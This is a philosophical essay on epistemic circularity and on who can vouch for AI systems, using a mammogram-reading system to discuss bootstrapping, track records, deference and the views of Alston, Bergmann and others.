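*Frictional Coherentism* (Wright 2011) quotes Sosa's version of the problem of the criterion. Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn from it leads to a circle, but dropping the requirement seems to let them use what they learn from the source to establish that it is reliable. Sosa's distinction between senses and instruments eases the problem for a thermometer, because people can check it with senses that they trust by default. The distinction helps less when someone checks one trained reader of images with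 another.

Some of a system's deliverances may deserve belief when others do not. Grindrod discusses a cancer-detection system whose designers took great care to avoid missing cancers but much less to avoid false alarms. Suppose that 10 women in every 1,000 have cancer, and that the mammogram system flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 healthy women. Then only one of the 892 women it labels "clear" has cancer, but 99 of the 108 it labels "suspicious" do not. Taken to mean that a woman is free of cancer, "clear" easily meets Sosa's condition, whereas "suspicious", taken to mean that she has cancer, is wrong eleven times out of twelve. A thermometer's user can see from its scale what each reading means, but here somebody must work out what each label is evidence for, and the answer changes with the proportion of women who have the disease.

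### Computational reliabilism

It can be rational to use a system without understanding how it computes its answers. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this idea in 2018 under the name "computational reliabilism". They were writing about computer simulations, many of which involve too many steps for any person to check, and Durán later extended the theory to some forms of machine learning. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) quote its central principle, that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process.

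Taken alone, the principle would allow the radiologist to be justified in the way that the clairvoyant Norman is on a simple externalist view, without any idea why. Durán and Formanek therefore also ask people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which for the mammogram system would mean checking that the program does what its design specifies and that its labels match known cases
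- robustness analysis, such as brightening the images slightly to see whether the labels change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- expert knowledge

All four lie largely outside the system's inner workings, so a hospital could use them even if nobody understood the network. But somebody has to decide which cases count as known and whether the hospitals where the system did well resemble this one. Durán and Formanek's account removes the need to explain the machine, and it describes well what a conscientious voucher would look at.

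Schmidt and Blatt think that the theory attributes reliability to the wrong thing. A person has to read and interpret a computer's output before it leads to a belief. In their example, a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may take this to mean that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable process in another.

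The difference can be large. Suppose the mammogram system labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 60 of its 100 mistakes are on the 100 images of women with breast implants. A new doctor who believes every label will be right 90% of the time. An experienced colleague ignores the labels on images with implants and reads those images herself. Of the 900 labels she accepts, 860 (about 96%) are correct. If the radiologist signs a statement that the system is 90% accurate, the figure is right for the new doctor's beliefs but too low for those her colleague takes from the labels.

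Schmidt and Blatt argue that how reliable a process has to be also depends on what is at stake. A driver who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may know it well enough if being wrong would mean a small fine, but perhaps not if it would mean disaster. Philosophers call this pragmatic encroachment, and some reject it, holding that stakes affect what people should do but not what they know. Either way, the hospital has to set a standard, and a correlation between the system's outputs and the facts could not show whether one missed cancer in 892 is acceptable.

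Most users cannot assess any of this, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions that certify systems. Their main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map shows only radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could walk into a laboratory where the contamination is not in anything solid. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think certifiers should examine the officer's training as well as the robot. They also think developers should give certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them.

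Schmidt and Blatt started from a theory about reliable processes and have arrived at something close to Sparrow and Flenady's voucher. They say that certifiers deserve trust because expert communities constantly scrutinise them, and they add that this depends on free speech. But Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's outputs are not evidence until somebody vouches for them, whereas computational reliabilism holds that a reliable system's outputs already justify belief, and that the certifier helps people find out which systems are reliable. The second account seems more plausible. If a hospital discovered an uncertified system that had correctly labelled ten years of images, it would have discovered some evidence about the women in those images, although it would need to do some work before it could know that it had.

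### How far a track record reaches

Duede (2022) challenges the analogy with instruments in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, arguing that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but not for the reasons that justify relying on thermometers. A model's performance on test data is a kind of track record, but training often produces many models that do equally well on the test and then behave very differently in use. In some fields, unusual cases are also collectively so common that no test set captures them all. If nobody can see which patterns a model has learned, nobody can tell from its record where it will fail.

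According to Duede, traditional instruments avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some exploit a physical process that occurs whenever the conditions are right, as when a radioactive particle passing through a Geiger counter sets off a cascade of electrons. People can rely on such a process before they understand it, as Galileo did when he improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses. Others, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure whose principles scientists understand and can defend. Duede thinks a trained network has neither a physical law nor a known principle behind it.

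There is arguably a physical connection, since X-rays pass through the breast to a detector, and what the detector records eventually leads to the label. But nothing guarantees that the connection will be the same elsewhere. Mercury expands in the same way in every hospital, whereas a pattern that indicates cancer in one group of women, on one make of scanner, may not indicate it in another group or on another make. A long record from the hospital's own scanners and patients is still a good reason to rely on the system there, provided that neither has changed much. Somebody has to notice when they do change, which isn't necessary with mercury.

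The person monitoring the system need not be better than it is at reading mammograms. Nobody can judge temperature by touch as well as a thermometer can measure it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with a system's verdict whenever the system is more reliable than they are. For example, if the system reads 950 of 1,000 images correctly and the radiologist reads 900 correctly, the system is right 50 more times than she is when they disagree. Unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about, she will do worse by following her own judgement.

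Lange still rejects the view, partly because users who defer completely can no longer notice when something has gone wrong. Lange thinks they should treat the output as one reason among others and hold back in some conditions, such as when a question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system. If the system does read images better than the radiologist, her own readings are a poor basis for vouching for it, because many of the disagreements she counts against it will be her own mistakes. An advocate of the instrument view can tell her to replace her readings with a better check, which is good advice if one exists.

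### Could an AI system have standing itself?

Language models are harder to compare with thermometers. The mammogram system only labels images, but a hospital could connect it to a language model that answers questions about each label. If someone asked why it marked an image as suspicious, the combined system might point to a cluster of white specks. If they then showed it an earlier image with the same specks, it might withdraw the label. From the outside, this would look much like a radiologist defending a reading to a colleague.

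Many philosophers who accept the ideas of Sellars and Brandom would call an AI system a sophisticated tool even if it defends its claims when prompted. Brandom requires anyone who makes a claim to undertake to defend it, and a system can produce a defence without having undertaken to do so. People may use its output as a premise, but they are responsible for it themselves, as they are with a thermometer reading. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) presents a view of this kind, in which language models "generate candidate moves in the inferential game" and human beings determine whether the moves count as good. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* likewise concludes that sophisticated behaviour cannot by itself establish that a system takes part in giving reasons, because that requires a normative status that current models lack.

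The argument sometimes also appeals to complexity. A deep network is so complicated that its users cannot check how it reached an output, so they cannot give the reasons they would owe anyone who challenged it. Koskinen makes a related point about research in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists trust one another as people who can take responsibility for what they do, but they can only rely on an AI application, and Koskinen considers this reliance blind because the application is opaque.

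Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's own theory to argue against excluding AI systems. Marchettoni argues that a system built on a deep network can be a rational agent, however complex the network is, provided it can play what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Such a system may have a place in the space of reasons.

Marchettoni seems to be right about complexity. When a review panel asks a radiologist for her reasons, it wants to hear about the specks on the image, not her neurons. Brandom's pottery expert couldn't name a single feature she relied on, and her colleagues credited her with knowledge anyway. If opacity disqualified a speaker, it would disqualify many people. But the panel assumes that the specks influenced the radiologist's verdict. A language model attached to a mammogram system might cite the specks when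 the label depended on a mark left by the scanner. People also misreport their reasons, so this is not a difference of principle, but it shows why transparency still matters. Marchettoni thinks giving AI systems a different place in the space of reasons reopens the debate about transparency.

Sparrow and Flenady, however, think that only a moral agent can give or evaluate reasons at all, so complexity isn't the main obstacle for them. The disagreement depends on what playing the game involves. If it involves producing relevant reasons, tracking what others have claimed and giving up claims that fail, a system might qualify by behaving well enough. But if a player must also be someone whom others can properly hold responsible, good arguments won't be enough for a system to qualify.

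If the combined system wrongly cleared a woman with cancer, the hospital could withdraw the system's permission to clear patients, as it might withdraw a radiologist's. As Salis understands sanctions, this need not hurt the system, but the system must take account of what others expect of it. A system that kept a record of its failures, narrowed its claims because of them and objected to unfair restrictions would partly meet this condition. It isn't clear that Brandom's theory of assertion requires anything more. Sparrow and Flenady also require the capacity for genuine remorse, but that requirement comes from their theory of moral responsibility.

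If Marchettoni is right and some system does qualify, the hospital no longer needs a human to answer for that system's labels. But standing in the space of reasons doesn't make anyone accurate, as the department that missed the faint cancers showed. The radiologists and the system would have to decide how far to believe each other. If the hospital asked the system whether its own labels were reliable, the system's answer would need the same kind of support as the radiologist's answer about herself.

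### Can one AI system vouch for another?

A hospital that wanted to avoid relying on its radiologist might ask a second AI system to examine the first. This could be worth doing. If 80 of the 100 mammogram systems on the market were good, and the AI auditor passed 95% of good systems and 10% of bad ones, it would pass 76 good systems and 2 bad ones. A hospital choosing at random from the systems that passed would have a 97% chance of getting a good one, compared with 80% if it chose from the whole market.

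These figures would be useful whether or not the auditor had any standing, so one machine can help provide the evidence needed to vouch for another. But the calculation uses the auditor's rates of 95% and 10%, which somebody must have found by running it on systems already known to be good or bad. If that knowledge came from a third system, the hospital would need evidence that the third system was reliable too. Two systems that passed each other would be like two radiologists who had certified each other, and models with similar training may also make the same mistakes.

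Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes that philosophers model an AI system as if it were a human testifier, without first settling whether machines can testify. They would use what they know about human testimony to reason about the system, and use words like "testify" only within the model. One question that carries over is how a layperson should choose between rival experts. If the auditor passes the mammogram system and another auditor fails it, a hospital that cannot assess either auditor is in the layperson's position. Lange would have users stop and reconsider when a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees. A hospital can apply this sensible rule only if it already has some idea of how reliable each auditor is.

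Vouching also involves answering for mistakes, which the auditor is less able to do. If it passes a system that later misses cancers, the hospital will want to know who should have caught the problem. Freiman reports the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's observation that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way somebody used the program, not the computer. Unless an auditor can have the kind of standing Marchettoni allows, the blame falls on the people who built it or chose to rely on it.

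### Grounds, responsibility and the circle

Each way of doing without the radiologist gives the hospital only part of what it wanted from her. An instrument provides evidence, but that doesn't make anyone responsible for the evidence. A machine with standing might answer for its claims, but its willingness to do so would not make them more likely to be true. Jülich likewise distinguishes providing grounds, which is all a certificate does, from accepting responsibility, which provides no grounds.

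Jülich thinks that reliability alone cannot entitle a system to give a flat yes or no in high-stakes matters, because a reliability figure describes a class of cases, whereas the person affected needs grounds for the claim made about her. A system that lacks a sufficient certificate for either answer should return "Undetermined". A certificate about the computation is not enough either. For example, a mathematical proof might show that the label on a mammogram would stay the same if the image were up to 2% brighter, but this would not establish whether the woman has cancer.

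In Jülich's main example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The certificate records that the standard for a serious case is $500,000. The citizen can accept the evidence about the payments and still ask why the threshold is not lower. The institutions that set the threshold must answer that question, not the machine. The mammogram system also has a threshold, above which it labels an image suspicious. A certificate could record that threshold and show that the system had applied it correctly, but somebody else would have to defend the choice of threshold.

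The circle arises when someone asks for grounds, either for believing the labels or for believing the person who says the labels are reliable. It does not arise for responsibility, because a person can be responsible without being a good judge. A law could make the hospital's director liable for every missed cancer, even if the director had not judged anything or relied on anyone's opinion of their judgement.

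The circle in the evidence is plainly of this kind. The circle in the standing is less obviously so, because standing has two parts. A radiologist with standing must answer challenges, and her colleagues can bring this about by agreeing to treat her that way. Others also accept her word as a reason, which they should do only if they have grounds for thinking her judgement is good. The circle affects this second part, because her colleagues' grounds depend on their own judgement, which people like her have approved.

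Doing without a human voucher would therefore leave the circularity largely in place. People who use an instrument still need grounds for thinking it reliable, and so do people who take the word of a machine with standing. Even if the hospital found a director to accept the blame and an insurer to pay for every missed cancer, the review panel could still ask what reason anyone had to believe the labels.

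## The view that the circle is vicious

The review panel could ask the radiologist whether her judgement is reliable, and treat a yes as a reason to believe her labels. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid explained what is wrong with relying on such an answer in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He wrote that when people doubt a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. Reid was criticising Descartes, who had worried that a malignant being might have given him deceptive faculties. Descartes tried to prove that there is a God who would not deceive him, but the proof relied on the reasoning that was in doubt. Reid thought that any argument for the reliability of our own faculties amounts to "no more than taking their own testimony for their veracity".

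Philosophers who think epistemic circles are vicious would object if someone vouching for an AI system used her own judgement to show that her judgement is reliable. She may be an excellent judge, but they would say that this gives her no more reason to think so than she had before.

### An argument from a track record

A professional would probably point to her record and not just say that she is reliable. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, set out an argument of this kind for the reliability of perception. Here are their five steps, adapted to a radiologist who checks her old readings by looking at the same images again:

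1. I judged image 1 to be clear, image 2 to be suspicious, and so on up to image 400. (Her written reports show this, so she doesn't need the skill under test.)
2. Those judgements were correct. (She knows this only from reading the images again, so this premise rests entirely on the skill under test.)
3. So I made those 400 judgements, and they were correct. (This combines steps 1 and 2, so it depends on the skill through step 2.)
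4. So I read accurately on all 400 occasions. (This restates step 3.)
5. So I am a reliable reader of mammograms. (This generalises from step 4.)

The conclusion isn't among the premises, and the reasoning after step 2 is the kind people use every day. If the correct answers in step 2 had come from biopsies, few people would object to the argument.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge and Cohen's coloured cards

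The best-known example of such reasoning comes from a 2000 paper by Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other way to check her fuel level. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She notes that the reading matches the state of the tank and counts this as a success for the gauge. After ten days she has recorded ten successes and no failures, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning "bootstrapping".

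Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, notes that Roxanne would have to be odd. Ordinary drivers have some check on the gauge because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they buy fuel. Bondy therefore suggests imagining that Roxanne never drives the family car but switches it on every day to look at the gauge.

Vogel used the example against reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her inductive reasoning are all reliable. If reliable processes were enough for knowledge, she would know after ten days that her gauge was reliable. Vogel thinks she plainly doesn't know this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that her problem can't be merely that she fails to persuade a doubter, since nobody in the story doubts the gauge.

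Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a version with no instrument. Someone who has no idea whether their colour vision works asks a helper to hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so they believe it is red and conclude that their vision worked. They do the same with every card and decide their colour vision is reliable. Cohen points out that they could have known before seeing the first card that every card would count as a success, so going through the cards could not confirm anything.

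Cohen allows one small exception. If the cards seemed to change colour from one moment to the next, that would be a sign of trouble, so it is slightly reassuring if they don't. But someone who always saw red things as green would also see steady colours. Similarly, if the radiologist rereads her 400 images and contradicts her earlier reports, she learns that she is inconsistent. If she doesn't contradict them, she can rule out some kinds of carelessness, but she will still have missed the faint cancers both times.

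### Why the match teaches nothing

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio is one way to measure what Roxanne has learned. It is the probability of her evidence if the gauge works, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the gauge does not work. Multiplying her earlier odds that the gauge works by this ratio gives her new odds.

Roxanne's evidence is that the reading matches her belief about the tank. Because she formed the belief by looking at the reading, the match is certain whether or not the gauge works, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she began with odds of 3 to 2 that the gauge works (a probability of 60%), her odds are still 3 to 2 after any number of matches.

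Suppose Roxanne had measured the fuel with a dipstick instead. If the gauge has five possible readings, a broken one that points at random will match the dipstick one time in five. A good gauge might match it 99.9% of the time. Each match has a likelihood ratio of 99.9% ÷ 20%, or about 5, so a single match raises the probability that the gauge works from 60% to 88%. After ten matches, the odds that it works are more than 14 million to 1, even though her notebook would contain the same ten ticks as it would without the dipstick.

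Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that people go wrong as soon as they trust an unverified source about anything, and that there is nothing especially wrong with using a source to assess itself. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing. The chance that its next answer is correct is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75%. Barnett calls this the source's expected reliability, and thinks people should be exactly that confident in an answer when nothing else favours yes or no.

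Anyone who is more than 75% confident in each answer has already begun to bootstrap. Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50% likely that the source is perfect and 50% likely that it is guessing. They ask it 100 questions and are 90% confident of each answer, so they should expect 90 correct answers. A perfect source would give 100 and a guesser about 50, so expecting 90 means thinking it 80% likely that the source is perfect (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90). But they have learned nothing about the source that would justify moving from 50% to 80%. If they were 75% confident in each answer, they would expect 75 correct answers, which is consistent with the 50% they started with.

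Some philosophers have tried to block the final conclusion while letting people like Roxanne keep their individual beliefs. Vogel proposed that nobody can justify believing that a rule is reliable by applying that same rule. Cohen replies that this blocks the reasoning too late, because it is already absurd to conclude from a single look at a card that one's colour vision worked. It is also hard to accept a perfect record and then refuse to explain it. By Barnett's calculation, a gauge that pointed at random would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million attempts, so anyone justified in believing in Roxanne's ten successes would be justified in calling the gauge reliable.

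Jonathan Weisberg proposed a different repair. Roughly, people may not draw a conclusion through an intermediate step if their original premises don't support that conclusion directly. Cohen thinks the result is very strange, since a person could believe that a card looks red and that it is red, but could not conclude that its apparent colour matches its real one.

If Barnett and Cohen are right, the radiologist's argument fails at step 2. She can't compile a record by treating her second readings as correct and then be suitably modest about what the record shows.

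Asking a source directly whether it is reliable can be slightly better than Roxanne's method, because the source might say no. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. If a stranger is equally likely to be a knight or a fool and claims to be a knight, the probability that he is one rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because every knight would say this but only half of the fools would. If he could also be a knave, and all three are equally likely, the claim raises the probabilities that he is a knight and that he is a knave equally, from 1/3 to 2/5, so his expected reliability stays at 50%.

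People who question a man's honesty usually suspect him of lying, not of answering at random, so Reid was right about the man. The radiologist is not a liar, but if she reads mammograms poorly in a way she can't detect, she will still say that she reads them well. She would be about as likely to say so if it were true, so her answer tells the panel very little.

### Always siding with oneself

A radiologist can make a related mistake when she compares her readings with the system's. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never hear the official results. You start out thinking your friend is as good a judge as you are. Suppose that whenever the two of you disagree about which horse won, you are entitled to be 70% confident that you are right. After many disagreements, you should then be almost certain that you have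 the better record and are therefore the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, since you have only compared two lists of opinions. He draws the parallel with Vogel's and Cohen's examples and concludes that you should give your friend's verdicts the same weight as your own.

Suppose the radiologist starts out thinking the system is as good as she is, and they disagree about 100 of 1,000 images. Each image either shows cancer or doesn't, so in each disagreement exactly one of the two is wrong. If she is 70% confident in her own verdict on each of the 100, and treats them as independent, she should be more than 99.9% sure that she did better than the system overall. If she also counts every disagreement as the system's mistake, her record will show 100 errors for the system and none for herself. She would have compiled the same record if the system had been right all 100 times, so the record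 has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that she reads images better than the system does.

Unlike Roxanne's gauge, which could not fail her test, the system can easily fail this radiologist's, because it loses a mark whenever it differs from her. Her method does assume, without testing it, that she is the better judge. She would be in Roxanne's position if she looked at the system's label first, adopted it as her own opinion and then recorded that they agreed.

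Elga allows people to favour their own view in some disagreements. If you knew beforehand that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you disagree on a hot day, you may reasonably be 80% confident that the friend is wrong. If a friend calculates that your share of a modest restaurant bill is $280 and you make it $28, you may favour your own figure, provided you would have expected to be right in disagreements of that kind. The radiologist may have similar grounds if, for instance, biopsies settled 100 earlier disagreements and showed that she was right in 80 of them.

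In that case the biopsies justify her confidence, and the new disagreements provide no further evidence for it. If she expects to be right in 80% of them and scores them accordingly, her results will show 80% only because she assumed it at the start.

Some philosophers hold what Elga calls the right-reasons view, that when two equally good judges disagree, one who has assessed the evidence correctly may keep to their verdict. Philosophers still dispute how far people should give way to their equals, and *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) defends a conciliatory view against several criticisms. Even if the right-reasons view is correct, it would be little help to someone vouching for a system. The panel can't tell by comparing the two lists whether the radiologist or the system assessed the images correctly, so the radiologist would still have to show the panel something else.

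Bondy makes a similar point against circular arguments in general. Someone who gazes into a crystal ball, or trusts their gut over the evidence, could give their method a flawless track record by using it to check itself. Since unreliable sources can produce such records too, a record of this kind gives nobody a reason to believe that a source is reliable. If there was already some other reason to believe it, all the support comes from that reason. Even Alston, who defended circular support, conceded that it doesn't separate reliable sources from unreliable ones, which is what a hospital wants a voucher to do.

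### Does the objection prove too much?

Everyone has to use perception to check whether perception is reliable. If doing so is always illegitimate, perhaps nobody is justified in believing anything they see. Cohen opens with this difficulty, which is the problem of the criterion applied to perception. If people had to be justified in thinking perception reliable before they could trust what they see, they could never start trusting it.

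The same problem arises for memory and reason. To confirm that their memories have usually been correct, people have to remember the times they checked. A proof that human reasoning is sound would convince only people who trusted their own reasoning enough to follow the proof.

Reid thought it was ridiculous to demand proof that our faculties are reliable, and illustrated this with a story about a lawyer. The lawyer admits that the witnesses against his client are honest and clearly remember what they describe, but argues that the jury must acquit because nobody has ever proved that distinct memories are accurate. Reid thought the judge and jury would only conclude that the lawyer's judgement had broken down. In his view, people must rely on their faculties without proof, and Descartes was wrong to think he could supply it. Reid therefore never meant his comparison with the honest man to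 undermine people's trust in their faculties.

This reply shows that people need to trust some sources before they have verified them, but it doesn't show that bootstrapping works. Suppose people are entitled to begin with 95% confidence in their colour vision. After Cohen's card test, they should still be 95% confident, since the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever confidence they start with. Someone can therefore accept that perception deserves trust by default and also hold that the card test is worthless. They would then have to explain why perception deserves that trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some explanations appeal to the fact that nobody could inquire into anything without such trust. That may show that trusting perception is sensible in practice, but a sceptic can agree and still deny that there is any reason to think perception is reliable.

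Another way to reject Roxanne's conclusion without becoming a sceptic is to require that knowledge be sensitive to the facts. On this view, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it had been false. If Roxanne's tank had not been full, the gauge would have shown a lower reading and she would not have believed the tank was full, so she can know that it is full. But if the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would still have believed that it was reliable, so she can't know that it is reliable.

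This condition fits the two cases, but it implies that if Roxanne checks the gauge only by reading it, she could know that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full without knowing that the reading is correct. Many philosophers find that hard to accept. The condition also rules out some ordinary knowledge that people gain by induction.

### Can the ban apply only to skills that other means can check?

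Barnett suggests that people might trust their own faculties, such as perception and memory, by default, but would first need evidence that external sources, such as fuel gauges and other people, are reliable. This would avoid general scepticism. But like Sosa's similar distinction between senses and instruments, it doesn't settle how far a radiologist may trust a skill she had to learn.

A better question is whether we can check the skill without using it. Every check on perception as a whole involves perceiving something, but we can check a radiologist's readings against biopsies. As Bondy notes, an argument from a track record stops being circular once an independent source has checked its premises, and most such arguments outside philosophy are of this harmless kind.

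Suppose that biopsies confirm 90% of a good reader's verdicts and 60% of a poor reader's. Each confirmation multiplies the odds that the radiologist is a good reader by 1.5. If the panel begins with even odds, ten confirmations in a row raise them to about 58 to 1. A failure would have divided the odds by four. The confirmations are evidence only because the biopsies could have contradicted the radiologist.

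The pathologist who examines the biopsies also uses eyesight and memory. This would matter if the panel doubted eyesight in general, as Reid's lawyer doubted memory in general. But the panel wants to know whether the person reading the mammograms can recognise faint cancers, and the pathologist doesn't need that skill to examine a slide. Similarly, a court should listen to a lawyer who points out that a witness was standing far away in the dark, because people can investigate that doubt, just as they can investigate the panel's.

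The same test applies to the circle in the radiologist's standing. If her colleagues would have approved of her no matter how badly she read images, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many of them there are. If they approve 95% of good readers and 40% of poor ones, their approval multiplies the odds that she is good by about 2.4, even if she helped to appoint some of them. So the circle that Sparrow and Flenady consider inevitable need not be vicious, but it will be in any profession whose members never turn anyone down.

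The restricted ban is harder to apply to the skill the hospital most needs from her, which is judging systems rather than images. She may have signed for only one or two systems. If she claims to be a good judge of systems because the ones she approved have all been good, and she knows this only because she still approves of them, she is reasoning as Roxanne did. The hospital could check her approvals by following the patients, although this might take years. Her rejections will be much harder to check, because nobody will learn what a rejected system would have found in the patients' images.

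## The view that the circle is harmless

A radiologist's judgement might be justified even if she can support it only by using it. Some philosophers say its justification depends on whether it is reliable, and that she need not have established this beforehand. Others say that people are entitled to trust their own basic judgement without having to earn that right. Both defences began as replies to sceptics about perception and memory. Vouching is a harder test for them, because someone who vouches has an audience that wants to know whether to believe her.

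### Alston's defence of circular support

According to Alston, an argument justifies a belief only if the person is justified in believing the premises, the premises support the conclusion, and the argument can give the conclusion some justification it didn't already have. Circular arguments seem certain to fail the last condition. If people had to be justified in believing that eyesight is reliable before they could trust their eyes on a particular occasion, then a list of correct sightings couldn't be what first justified that belief.

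Alston denies that people must first believe that eyesight is reliable before they can be justified in believing what they see. He suggests that someone who believes something because it appears to be so is justified if they lack strong enough reasons to the contrary. A child who has never wondered whether eyes are reliable can therefore be justified in believing there is a goldfinch outside the window. The child does act as if eyesight were reliable, which Alston calls assuming it "practically", but need not be justified in this assumption. Someone who later collects many such beliefs and infers from them that eyesight is reliable may be justified in believing so for the first time.

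Alston does not demand more, because the demand would never end. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies a belief only if one is also justified in thinking that such experiences are trustworthy. The experience and this extra belief together form a new ground, and by the same reasoning that ground should not be enough until one is justified in thinking that it is trustworthy too. At some stage a ground has to be enough by itself, and he asks why it shouldn't be the original experience.

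Alston accepts that people may lose confidence in an argument for the reliability of eyesight when they notice that they are assuming eyesight is reliable in order to make it. But he thinks the argument still justifies its conclusion if they go through with it, because their doubts don't change whether its premises are justified.

Suppose the radiologist rereads her 400 old images, finds that her first readings were right, and infers that she is reliable. If a principle like Alston's covers trained judgement as well as eyesight, and she does read images well, she is justified in her second readings and so in her conclusion. Alston and his critics therefore disagree about her premises, not about what she infers from them. Vogel objected that reliabilism allows arguments of this kind.

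### "A stone instead of bread"

Alston was uneasy about this himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1993 book in which he admits that a circular argument for the reliability of perception succeeds only if perception is in fact reliable. The same is true of a circular argument for crystal-ball gazing. He said that such an argument offers "a stone instead of bread", because people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

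The admission is puzzling, since Alston had argued that a circular argument can establish that perception is reliable, not merely that it is reliable if it is reliable. The encyclopedia suggests that he sometimes used "show" to mean giving a good argument with justified premises, and sometimes to mean convincing an audience. Alston had already said in 1986 that a circular argument could not rationally persuade anyone who rejected its conclusion in practice as well as in theory, though it could lead someone who had always relied on their eyes to believe explicitly that eyesight is reliable.

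Suppose 100 radiologists reread their own old images, and each reports having been right. If 70 are good readers and 30 are poor, Alston's theory implies that the 70 may now be justified in thinking themselves reliable and that the 30 are not. But all 100 reports look the same, so a hospital director who receives one has a 70% chance of dealing with a good reader, the same as before she opened it.

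Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, argues that even the 70 have gained nothing. Someone with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk and notices nothing sour has no reason to think it is fresh, because sour milk would have smelled the same to them. Bondy also uses reliabilism to argue against Alston's conclusion. Inferring that a source is reliable from its own unverified answers is itself an unreliable way of forming beliefs, since many kinds of bad sources can pass. In the example, this method gives 30 false conclusions out of 100, and it would do far worse if crystal balls were among the candidates. So a reliabilist could accept that the premises are justified and still deny that the conclusion is.

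A defender of Alston might reply that an inference is at fault only when it leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The 30 poor readers started from false premises, and the 70 good ones all reached a true conclusion. Whether the 30 should count against the inference depends on how broadly one describes the radiologist's way of forming her belief. Alston calls this a "thorny question" for reliability theories, and Brandom found much the same difficulty in the county full of fake barns. Either answer is of little use to the hospital, because it doesn't know which 70 readers are the good ones.

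### Bergmann on sources that nobody doubts

Michael Bergmann, another defender of circular support, accepts that some of it is worthless. Bondy quotes an example from Bergmann in which a juror doubts whether a witness named Hank is trustworthy. A second juror mentions overhearing Hank claim to be trustworthy, and the first juror declares that this settles the matter.

Bergmann's explanation is that the first juror already doubted Hank. In his view, circularity is malignant if the person seriously doubts the source, or ought to, before forming the circular belief. Otherwise it is benign. A serious doubt is one strong enough to make someone withhold judgement about the source or think it unreliable. Bergmann explains in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism* that such a doubt undermines everything the source delivers, including the premises of any argument drawn from it. A woman who suspects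 that her colour vision is faulty can't restore her trust in it by looking at coloured objects. But if she is merely considering the possibility, as a philosophy student might, she is still entitled to believe what she sees. Bergmann concludes that circular arguments can't convince sceptics, but that other people can use them to learn that their faculties are reliable.

He also argues that most of his opponents are no better off. Nearly everyone who isn't a sceptic thinks that some beliefs are justified without being inferred from others, because they meet some condition, such as fitting a person's experience. A belief could seem to someone to meet the condition when it didn't. If a sceptic asks these philosophers how they know this isn't happening to them, they will have to rely on beliefs of the kind in question.

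Bergmann accepts an awkward consequence of this argument. A crystal-ball gazer's beliefs could be consistent, confirm one another and conflict with nothing she knows from other sources, and there may be no philosophical argument that would persuade her that she is deluded. Bergmann can still say that his perceptual beliefs are justified and that hers only seem to be, and hope that she will escape her delusion. That position may be tolerable for a philosopher, but a hospital choosing between two confident radiologists needs some way to find out which one's confidence is unjustified.

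Bergmann's own theory isn't a simple form of reliabilism. As Fumerton explains in a review of Bergmann's 2006 book *Justification Without Awareness*, the theory counts a belief as justified only if the person doesn't take it to be defeated and it comes from properly functioning faculties that aim at truth and are reliable in the environment for which they were "designed", whether by a maker or by evolution. People whose faculties developed in a good environment could therefore remain justified in a bad one, even if most of their beliefs there were false.

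If the theory extends to trained skills, it gives an odd result for vouching. Suppose the radiologist learned to read images from one make of scanner, then moved to a hospital that uses another make, on which half the cancers look different. She would miss those cancers, but her readings might still be justified by Bergmann's standard until she had some reason to suspect a problem. That seems fair if the question is whether to blame her, but it would be a bad reason to accept her signature.

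Fumerton objects to theories of this type in general. If a person can satisfy a condition without any way to discover that they do, satisfying it gives them no more assurance that their belief is true. Fumerton doubts that satisfying such a condition is an interesting kind of justification. An externalist could reply that assurance is separate from justification, but assurance is a large part of what the hospital is asking for.

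### Reasoning towards equilibrium

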